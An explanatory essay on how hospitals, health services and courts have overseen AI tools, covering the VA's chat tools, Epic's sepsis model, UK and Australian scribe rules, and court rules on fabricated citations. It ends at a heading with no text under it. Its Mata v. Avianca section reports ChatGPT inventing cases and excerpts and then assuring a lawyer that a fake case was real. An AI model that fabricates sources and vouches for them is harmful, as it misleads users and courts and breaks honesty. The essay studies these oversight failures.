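Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a simple remedy for too little trust in later experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only small adjustments. The tight limits kept people from doing much damage to forecasts that were better than their own. The same limits would be dangerous with a tool that sometimes makes large mistakes, because users could see that an answer was badly wrong and be unable to correct it.

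## How hospitals put AI into use without a way to check it

A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before looking at the AI's protects her own patients, but the hospital learns nothing from the errors she catches unless someone collects them. Suppose 1,000 doctors each draft ten notes a week with a chatbot, and one draft in 100 leaves out a drug allergy. If the doctors catch 80 of the 100 faulty drafts, 20 reach patients' records every week. Each doctor gets a faulty draft about once in ten weeks and, if she notices the fault, corrects it and reasonably assumes it was an isolated mistake. Anyone who saw all 100 would notice the pattern and might be able to fix it by rewriting a prompt.

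Hospitals can end up with no way to check an AI tool through a series of decisions that each look sensible. Managers class the tool as low-risk, which means nobody has to test it. They make users responsible for checking its output instead, and then see no need to record which text came from AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs made all of these decisions about its chat tools.

### Two chatbots and a note-taker

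The Department of Veterans Affairs lets its staff use two general chat tools with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in details of a case, ask for a summary or a draft note, and copy the result into the patient's record. When inspectors reviewed the tools, neither could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. The department has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

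The department can't measure how much of this use is clinical. The best indication is an app that two employees built for sharing prompts. VA OIG found 135 prompts in it and classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarizing and 6 for other purposes. People who share prompts are probably keener on AI than most, so the proportion may not be typical. But the department's AI leaders ran the site that hosted the app, so they could have seen that staff were using the tools for patient care.

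Under federal rules, an AI use is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health or safety. An agency must test such a tool before deployment, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. Veterans Affairs applied this label to its Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the note. It did not apply the label to the chat tools, although most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job.

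VA OIG rejected the leaders' comparison of the chat tools to search engines, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a medical record. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." That was a fair reading of part of the White House budget office's memo, which tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy but also to manage AI in proportion to its risks.

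A nurse shouldn't need an impact assessment to tidy up an email, but the department could have classed each use instead of each product and tested the drafting of clinical notes. One of its AI leaders acknowledged that the chat tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions", which is a good reason to test them before doctors use them for clinical work.

Staff got tip sheets and general training, but nobody at the department evaluated the prompts they shared. A doctor who uses a colleague's prompt may therefore repeat its faults. The inspectors were more careful when they used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They used standardized prompts that had already been evaluated, and they checked the output against the originals.

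### Notes that nobody can trace

AI leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not coordinate with its National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced AI chat tools. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a memo issued in January 2026, warned that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two offices ran the health system's AI work through an informal collaboration, and one of them had a staff of three.

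The center's AI lead had anticipated the problem. In 2025 the center asked the Defense Health Agency, which uses the same system for reporting medical errors, to add AI to the list of possible causes, but the request led to no formal decision. The inspectors found no mention of AI in the system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The AI lead explained that a safety manager might file a report according to what happened to the patient and never identify AI's part in it. Task & Purpose noted that the January memo described no specific case in which the tools had put a patient at risk. The inspectors would have had difficulty finding such a case without better records.

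Tracing AI-drafted notes matters most after someone discovers a fault. Suppose a hospital learns that one prompt leaves out drug allergies, and staff have used it for 200 of the last 100,000 notes. If each AI-drafted note had a label naming the tool and the prompt, staff could find and recheck those 200 in about 17 hours, at five minutes each. Without labels, they would have to recheck all 100,000, which would take one person working full time about four years.

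Doctors may not label AI-written text reliably. A doctor who has rewritten half of an AI draft may not know whether it still needs a label, and a doctor who copies and pastes text into the record has to remember to add one. Surveys suggest that some doctors use unapproved chatbots, and they are unlikely to label anything. A tool that writes directly into the record could add the label automatically.

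### What the department promised

VA OIG made three recommendations in June 2026 and did not ask the department to switch the chat tools off. It said the department should define which clinical uses of the tools it permits and who oversees them, consider whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools, and cover AI risks in its patient safety programs, with staff training on how to report problems.

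The department agreed with the second and third recommendations, and with the first "in principle". It promised guidance on testing before use, continued monitoring and ways to make AI use transparent, all by April 2027. It had already responded to the January memo by giving the patient safety center a seat on an AI committee and planning to add an AI category to the error-reporting system.

The promised guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use, which could encourage staff to hide such use. John Bartrum, the plan's most senior backer, who signed the response, resigned less than a year into the job, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*. VA OIG lists all three recommendations as open.

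The department plans to expand the scribe gradually (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). The expansion may do more for safety than the guidance if doctors who can use the scribe stop drafting notes with the chat tools.

Veterans Affairs had approved its chat tools, but it knew little more about AI-written notes than a hospital that had banned chatbots and done nothing further. Even after a tool is approved, oversight requires someone to create the records and read them.

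### The sepsis model that hospitals adopted before outsiders tested it

Hospitals made a similar mistake before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that used patients' records to score their risk of sepsis and alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Like today's embedded AI, the model came as part of software that hospitals already used, though it was not generative AI.

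The best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), appeared three years later. It compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. According to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich), the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

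Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital that saw only Epic's accuracy figure might not have known to ask how Epic had defined sepsis.

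Michigan's result wasn't a reliable guide for other hospitals either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital had to test the model on its own patients to find out how well it worked there.

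#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals could tune with their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it beat the old version in all four. To compare the health systems, they chose the cutoff score in each that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

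| Health system | Cutoff score, out of 100 | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13 percent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26 percent |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25 percent |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20 percent |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff, it would have caught fewer of its sepsis cases. Most alerts were still false at every hospital, which gives doctors a reason to ignore them. The test also left out patients who had sepsis within an hour of arriving and no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's cases, and when they are included, its cutoff caught about 42 percent of all sepsis there.

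Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored patients for more than five months without showing clinicians the results. At one cutoff it would have caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find each one.

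Hospitals don't always replace a tool when evidence shows it is weak. Wong and colleagues wrote that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original. Some that kept the original may have tested it and found that it worked well on their patients.

Researchers could still check the sepsis model years later because they had its scores to compare with patients' outcomes, but nobody can do the same for the notes that Veterans Affairs staff wrote with a chatbot.

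### Perth's ban and what replaced it

Some hospitals started with a ban. On May 8, 2023, Perth's South Metropolitan Health Service in Western Australia emailed staff to stop using ChatGPT and similar tools for any work involving patient or sensitive information. The order went to five hospitals, according to Calafiore (2023) in *ChatGPT warning issued to doctors amid calls for national regulation*. One doctor had used a chatbot to write a discharge summary, though the service's chief executive said nothing in it could identify the patient. The Medical Republic's *Ban on bot use when patient data involved* quotes the email, which gave confidentiality and unknown security risks as the reasons. The ban was narrow and, like the Space Force's pause, mainly concerned data.

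The service was already trying an approved alternative, a program that typed what clinicians dictated. De Toni, one of the service's project officers, called the year-long trial unsuccessful in *How can digital scribes improve healthcare?* (2024). The software was accurate, but few clinicians adopted it because they couldn't spare two hours for training. Some also felt uncomfortable dictating in open-plan offices, and others wanted a tool that would listen to the whole consultation and write the note. The trial therefore did little to reduce the paperwork that makes chatbots tempting.

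The state had no full set of rules until September 2025, when it introduced a policy for all its public health services. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) also covers work on private devices and requires each service to report every year on whether it complies. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025) allows staff to use only approved systems, and requires services to test them with local data and monitor them afterwards. It also requires suppliers to say when they add an AI feature and let the customer opt out, a condition that would have helped American schools in their dispute with Google.

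This reversal counts as learning, at least on paper, because it keeps the safeguards that worked. The state still bars staff from putting patients' information into public chatbots without specific approval, but it now offers a way to approve other tools. It also requires services to keep records of AI use. Staff must disclose the model and prompts they used for official briefings, though it is less clear whether a note in a patient's file needs the same detail. The services fill in their own compliance reports, so much depends on how often the state uses its power to audit them.

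Other Australian health services have also allowed some uses of AI and not others. NSW Health (2024) told staff not to use ChatGPT for any clinical purpose but allowed it for tasks such as thinking up ideas for a team event. In Queensland, Metro South Health began rolling out an AI scribe in June 2026 after a trial. The health service reports that the scribe saves doctors an average of 59 minutes a day. It also reports that more than 70 percent of patients in the trial felt their clinician spent more time with them, but neither figure measures how often the scribe's notes were wrong.

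### England's warning about unapproved note-takers

In England, doctors began using AI note-takers before anyone had established that the products met national standards. NHS England published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* in April 2025. In a letter that June, the health service's national chief clinical information officer warned that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The officer also ordered hospitals and family doctors to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet the standards, as HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reported. The government was about to speed up the adoption of these tools, so the order was not a swing against AI.

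In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry of suppliers, who self-certify that they meet its requirements. To join, a supplier had to register its product as a Class I medical device. But in July the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, confirmed that tools intended only to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest billing-style codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

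The industry group techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's decision in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). BMJ's *AI scribes* reported dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who said the decision relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess. In the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the college's digital health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, warned that weak regulation now "risks a much larger correction further down the line." She thought patient safety incidents could destroy confidence in the tools and lead to stricter rules.

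Under the old requirement, a product could be registered as a Class I device without independent testing, because British rules require an outside body to certify devices only from Class IIa upwards. The bigger weakness is that the classification depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) describes two note-takers that work identically, but only one is a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Either could mislead the next doctor by leaving a patient's chest pain out of a summary. Veterans Affairs had a similar problem when it treated the scribe and the chat tools differently although staff used both to write notes.

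NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders, leaves users responsible for checking everything the tools produce. But it also gives boards duties that Veterans Affairs had neglected. Boards should monitor risks, make incident reporting clear and secure the right to check a product's performance when its supplier updates the AI model. The letter doesn't include instructions to count errors or mark which notes a tool drafted, so a hospital could follow it fully and still be unable to find the affected notes after a faulty update. NHS England plans to publish more guidance on evaluation and monitoring by the end of 2027.

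## How courts moved towards a duty to verify

Courts found out about AI errors early because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, whereas a hospital may never find the patient notes that an AI tool got wrong. Courts could also deal with these errors under an existing rule that a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents. Since 2023, judges have disagreed about whether that rule is enough or whether AI needs rules of its own.

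### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the judge, P. Kevin Castel, to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel.

Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for such claims. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a "super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, then to provide cases, then for more cases, and it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but read none of the cases.

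Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel couldn't find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz sent excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. One was from a supposed appeals court ruling called *Varghese*, which began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz admitted on May 25, twelve weeks after the original filing, that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

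Schwartz had passed up several chances to find out sooner. He had looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but assumed it might be unpublished or hard to get. That looks like automation bias, though Castel didn't believe all of his account. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and signed the filing without checking it.

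Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided the truth and misled him, and he wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had told the truth in March or April.

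Castel attached the fake *Varghese* to his opinion, and the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its text, with links, as if it were law. Both fixed this within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and both now put a warning on any decision that discusses fake citations. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to describe the danger.

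### What the count of fabricated citations shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. He also includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. At the end of 2025 the database held about 712 decisions worldwide, roughly 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 American decisions, according to the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026).

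Vaquill AI downloaded the database and counted the American cases that involved a lawyer. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026.

Only some of these entries record a punished lawyer, although the figures are often mistaken for a count of punished lawyers. People without lawyers account for 885 of the American entries, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain. Among the lawyers' cases, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but some of the amounts are the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

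The database also can't show how common fabricated citations are, because Charlotin counts only cases in which somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. Nobody knows how many fabrications went unnoticed, or how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Even the number of published decisions is uncertain. In early June 2026 Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

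The entries are more useful for showing what kinds of error reach a judge and who makes them. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the law firms in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and found that half were solo practices and another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers (*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, 2025). Such firms are often short of time, staff and research subscriptions, as Schwartz's was. But small practices also make up much of the American legal profession, and Pfefferkorn didn't compare their share of these cases with their share of all court filings. Large firms may also have more people to catch a fake citation before filing.

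Lawyers used a wider range of tools than the *Mata* case might suggest. A court or lawyer named the tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyers' cases. ChatGPT appeared in about half of those, but 30 to 40 involved a product sold specifically to lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Newer versions may do better. A firm that banned ChatGPT but trusted everything its legal research service produced would still have missed some of these errors.

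### Bans, disclosure and certification

After *Mata*, individual judges began issuing orders about AI. A few banned lawyers from using it in filings at all. Like the schools' bans, these bans are hard to define, because AI is now part of the tools lawyers use to find and check real cases. New York's courts define AI so broadly that a ban using their definition might cover an ordinary search.

Other judges allowed AI but required lawyers to disclose its use. Disclosure lets a judge check an AI-assisted brief more closely, but the lawyers who most need checking are the least likely to disclose. Honest lawyers also have a reason to hesitate, because people tend to think less of work once they know AI was involved. Judges need disclosure less than hospitals do. A hospital that discovers a faulty prompt has to know which notes came from it, while a court can look up every citation in a brief without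 knowing who or what wrote it.

A third group of judges wanted lawyers to certify that they had checked their work. This at least forces a lawyer to think about the problem before filing. But a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases can also sign a certificate without checking. LoDuca, for example, declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they know AI is unreliable and then file a brief with AI errors anyway.

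The remaining option was to rely on lawyers' existing duties. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies a belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel didn't need an AI rule to punish Schwartz and LoDuca, because the invented cases in their filing weren't existing law.

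#### Why the Fifth Circuit dropped its rule

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certification about AI from everyone who filed there. Lawyers objected, and in 2024 the court decided against the rule and gave little explanation. The most likely reason is that the rule would have added little to what filers already certified by signing.

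*Fletcher v. Experian* fits that explanation. In February 2026 the court fined a lawyer in the case $2,500 for AI errors, although it had no special rule against them. The judges wrote that they would probably have imposed less if she had taken responsibility and been more forthcoming. By then the court could cite 239 American cases from Charlotin's database in which lawyers had submitted AI hallucinations. The increase doesn't prove that dropping the rule was a mistake, since many of the cases came from courts whose judges did have AI orders.

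#### Conflicting orders

When judges write separate rules, a lawyer who appears in several courtrooms has to keep track of each judge's requirements. By November 2025, the law firm Greenberg Traurig was publishing a table of these requirements in *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). A lawyer might check every citation and still break a rule by leaving out a disclosure statement that one judge requires.

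Florida had the same difficulty. Several of its judicial circuits required people to disclose AI use and certify their filings' accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), called these orders reasonable but said they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations". Since June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a court filing in the state has had to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and courts can punish signers whose representations are wrong. Local courts may no longer add their own AI requirements.

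New York's state courts took a similar approach two weeks earlier, but left judges more freedom. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), courts should not prohibit AI in filings or require people to disclose it. Judges may still write their own rules, and the court system encourages those who do to adopt its model. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI must carefully review the filing, and their signature certifies that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. The policy doesn't bind federal judges in New York, so lawyers in their courts may still need Greenberg Traurig's table.

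Black (2026), a lawyer who works for a legal software company, objected in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* that both states' rules were redundant because lawyers have always had to read the cases they cite. Black argued that courts should educate the profession and punish carelessness under existing rules. New York's policy partly supports this objection, since it states that these duties apply whether or not anyone used AI.

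But under the new wording, lawyers represent that the cases they cite exist. That leaves them much less room to defend a false citation than Rule 11 does, because Rule 11 lets them argue that their inquiry was reasonable. Florida's rule also got rid of the conflicting orders, which the old duties had failed to prevent. It applies to all false citations, including mistyped ones, so no one has to prove that AI was responsible.

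Florida's wording leaves a gap because it mentions only legal authorities. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone checking only the citations could miss invented testimony. Florida also requires signers to have good grounds for what they file, which should cover such testimony, but New York's phrase "or other material" covers it more clearly. Somebody has to read the trial record to catch it, which takes far longer than looking up a case.

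### People without lawyers

The duty to verify assumes that the person who signs a filing can check it. A lawyer has training, a license to lose and usually a subscription to a legal database. Someone fighting an eviction alone may have only a free chatbot, and may not know that a citation refers to a document anyone can look up. A judge's special order on AI helps people even less if they don't know such orders exist.

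Courts often seem to take this into account. Charlotin lists 27 American entries from late April 2026 for people without lawyers, of which 16 record a warning and none records a fine. But their cases can still suffer. A judge in Arizona struck one person's motion, and an appeals court in Iowa treated another's arguments as abandoned because they lacked valid support. Someone with a good claim could therefore lose it because of a chatbot's errors.

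Pfefferkorn called it a scandal that AI tools had failed so many people who couldn't afford a lawyer. She didn't think ethics opinions or training for lawyers would solve the problem, as these don't reach people without one. A plain warning on the court's filing form, with a link to a free case search, would probably help them more than another certificate. It would also help the other side, which has to pay a lawyer to look for cases that don't exist.

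New York's model rule applies to people without lawyers and explains plainly that AI can invent citations. It also warns them that they face the same penalties as lawyers. That may be fair to an opponent who has wasted money on fake cases, but the warning doesn't explain how to tell a real case from an invented one.

### The judges who withdrew their own orders

In the summer of 2025 two federal judges issued faulty orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both that October to ask what had happened.

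Julien Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case without telling anyone. Neals already prohibited generative AI in legal research and drafting, but he had only told his staff about the rule verbally. The intern's law school also prohibited it. Henry Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary order in a case brought by a teachers' group. He didn't mention any rule against using AI this way.

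Both judges said that their chambers normally put drafts through several rounds of review, including a citation check, and that somebody had released an early draft by mistake. Neither explained how an unreviewed draft reached the public record. If their accounts are complete, the normal review might have caught the errors, but these drafts never went through it, so they give no evidence of how well it works. The litigants did the checking instead, as Avianca's lawyers had. Defense lawyers wrote to Neals about the mistakes in his opinion three weeks after he issued it, and the defendants in Wingate's case asked him to clarify his order within days.

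The judges chose different remedies. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened the review of his opinions. Wingate now has a second law clerk check every draft independently before he sees it, and his staff print every case they cite and attach it to the final draft. A written ban means an intern can't claim not to have known the rule, but two bans had already failed to stop this intern. Wingate's printouts would expose an invented case whatever its source, but would be less useful for catching factual errors.

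Even Neals's ban allows some AI. He distinguished drafting with generative AI from using common research tools in which AI is now unavoidable, and both judges said their citation checkers included AI. Other judges and law professors criticized the ban and argued that courts had more to gain by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

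A false citation can do more damage in an order than in a brief, because people have to obey an order. According to Charlotin's entry for *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case, both a prosecutor and a judge cited invented cases. In May 2026 the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

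### How many federal judges use AI

AI use in judges' chambers extends beyond the two withdrawn orders. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so every week or every day. Legal research was by far the most common purpose.

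Even when a survey's sample is random, the results can be skewed if some people choose not to answer. Judges who like AI might have been keener to reply, or those who use it quietly might have chosen not to. Even if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used it, the 69 who said they had would make up about 14 percent of the sample, and the true figure could be anywhere above that. Only six appeals judges replied, so we can learn almost nothing about them from the survey.

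The judges also described their rules for staff:

| Policy on AI in chambers | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4 percent |
| Permitted | 25.9 percent |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6 percent |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4 percent |
| No official policy | 24.1 percent |

Most of the remaining judges presumably had no staff. These categories differ less than they sound. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it for research in Westlaw, while one who "permitted and encouraged" it forbade its use in writing orders. Many of the rules in effect allow AI for research but not for making decisions or writing. One judge with no official policy said that lawyers and staff could use AI, search Google or call a cousin, because "I care about the result being correct."

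Another judge let clerks try CoCounsel, an AI research tool, then prohibited AI for research and decisions because the team agreed that its risks outweighed its benefits. Unlike most school bans, this one followed a test. But the judge didn't describe what the clerks measured, and a few clerks can't test a tool on many cases.

Training lagged behind use. About 61 percent of the judges said that court administrators hadn't offered them any AI training, or that they weren't sure. Roughly three-quarters of those who remembered an offer had attended.

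### Rules for courts' own staff

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent all judges and staff interim guidance on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's faulty order. The guidance allows them to experiment with AI but warns against using it for core work such as deciding cases. It recommends verifying everything AI produces and reminds them that they are accountable for it, according to the office's 2025 letter to Grassley. Because these are recommendations, Neals could keep his ban while another judge encouraged the use of AI.

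New York's state courts issued firmer rules that October. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) sets out a policy that applies to all judges and staff, on both court and personal devices. They may use only approved AI tools, and only after training. At least four other states, California, Delaware, Illinois and Arizona, had adopted similar guidelines within the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025).

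New York's list of approved products includes the free version of ChatGPT, but under the court's policy, approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. The policy calls general-purpose chatbots "not suitable for legal writing and legal research". Nobody may give a public chatbot any document filed in a case, even one that is open to the public, because a judge might seal it later. A clerk could therefore ask ChatGPT to improve a job description but not to summarize a brief. Veterans Affairs didn't distinguish between safety and suitability for a task when it approved its chat tools for use with patients' information.

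| Rule | Who it covers | AI allowed? | Disclosure | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2026 | Anyone who signs a filing | Yes | Local courts may not require it | The signer |
| New York, 2026 | Lawyers and parties | Yes | Not required under state policy | The signer |
| New York, 2025 | State judges and court staff | Approved tools, after training | No general requirement | The user |
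| Federal guidance, 2025 | Federal judges and court staff | Yes, with cautions | Users should consider it | The user |

All four make the person who used the tool or signed the work responsible for checking it. None requires a court to record how often that person misses an error, so a court could overlook a pattern of errors just as a hospital could.

Federal rulemakers have concentrated instead on machine-generated evidence. Their proposed Rule 707, which they opened for public comment in August 2025, would apply when no expert testifies about such evidence, and it wouldn't affect false citations in a brief. In October 2025 the Administrative Office said the committees responsible for civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy procedure had no proposals about AI before them, though they might take up the issue if the existing rules proved inadequate.

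### Whether the duty has reduced fabricated filings

Courts had a duty to verify before ChatGPT existed, and recorded fabrications multiplied anyway. That doesn't prove that the duty fails. The number of cases depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often those filings contain a fabrication, and how often somebody catches it and a judge writes about it:

*recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication × share caught and reported*

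Courts caught American lawyers filing fabrications in about 2.25 times as many cases per month in 2026 as in 2025. If courts caught the same share of fabrications in both years and lawyers prepared three times as many filings with AI, the share of those filings with a fabrication fell by a quarter. If the number of AI-assisted filings rose by only half, that share rose by half. Courts may also have become better at catching fabrications, which would increase the number of cases even if lawyers' behavior stayed the same. Nobody has measured lawyers' AI use or courts' detection rates well enough to choose between these explanations.

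Decisions also lag behind the filings they discuss. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers for a brief filed the year before (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Many of the 2026 cases must reflect what lawyers did in 2025, and it is too early to see any effect from the rules New York and Florida introduced in June.

Penalties alone may not make lawyers check. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour a lawyer could bill at $300, an unchecked brief has a 5 percent chance of containing an invented case, and someone catches 80 percent of those. At the median payment of $3,000, skipping the check costs the lawyer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $3,000, or $120, which is less than the hour is worth. Most of the lawyers in Charlotin's database didn't pay even that. Lawyers have other reasons to check, such as keeping their clients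 and license, but an overworked lawyer who believes the tool is accurate may not think about them.

The duty seems to work well for deciding who is responsible. Courts have rejected the excuse that a chatbot misled the lawyer, and they have also rejected partial corrections. In Oregon, a lawyer deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, and the judge called it a coverup. Several courts have also tied the penalty to what a lawyer did once someone pointed out the problem, which gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes quickly. In the Delaware case, the judge spared a third lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

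That helps limit the damage from a false citation after someone finds it. Courts could prevent more of them by checking citations automatically when a lawyer files a brief. Software for this exists, including a checker that Charlotin built. Automatic checks would catch invented cases more easily than real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed, so the lawyer would still have to read the cases.

The same software could help courts find out whether their rules work. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track AI incidents in filings nationally, and a count alone wouldn't be enough. A court would have to check a random sample of filings from before and after a new rule. If 1 percent of filings contained an invented case and the rule halved that, the court would need about 4,700 filings from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. A program that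 looks up citations could manage that many, which would be a huge job for law clerks.

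## Why the swings repeat

One explanation for the repeated swings is that leaders react to harm that appears late, and they overcorrect because they can't yet see the effect of their last correction. A court that samples its filings can find out within weeks whether lawyers are inventing cases. But in the Chinese county where students took up AI on their own, the full loss in exam scores took about two years to appear, and a school district could change its rules several times in that period.

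When New York announced its 2026 moratorium, several speakers recalled having been late before. Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former math teacher, said that the state had more than a decade of research on phones and social media by the time it banned phones in schools. He was happy to be "not waiting a decade again", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. He also recalled Photomath, an app from the late 2010s that let students photograph a math problem and copy every step of the answer. The education department had no policy on it, so teachers had to cope alone. Rita Joseph, a council member and former teacher, remembered schools making mistakes by adopting classroom technology too fast.

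These are all memories of allowing too much. None of the speeches mentioned the city's 2023 block on ChatGPT, which its chancellor had attributed to "knee-jerk fear". Officials who remember only one kind of mistake are likely to overcorrect for it.

### A simple model of late reactions

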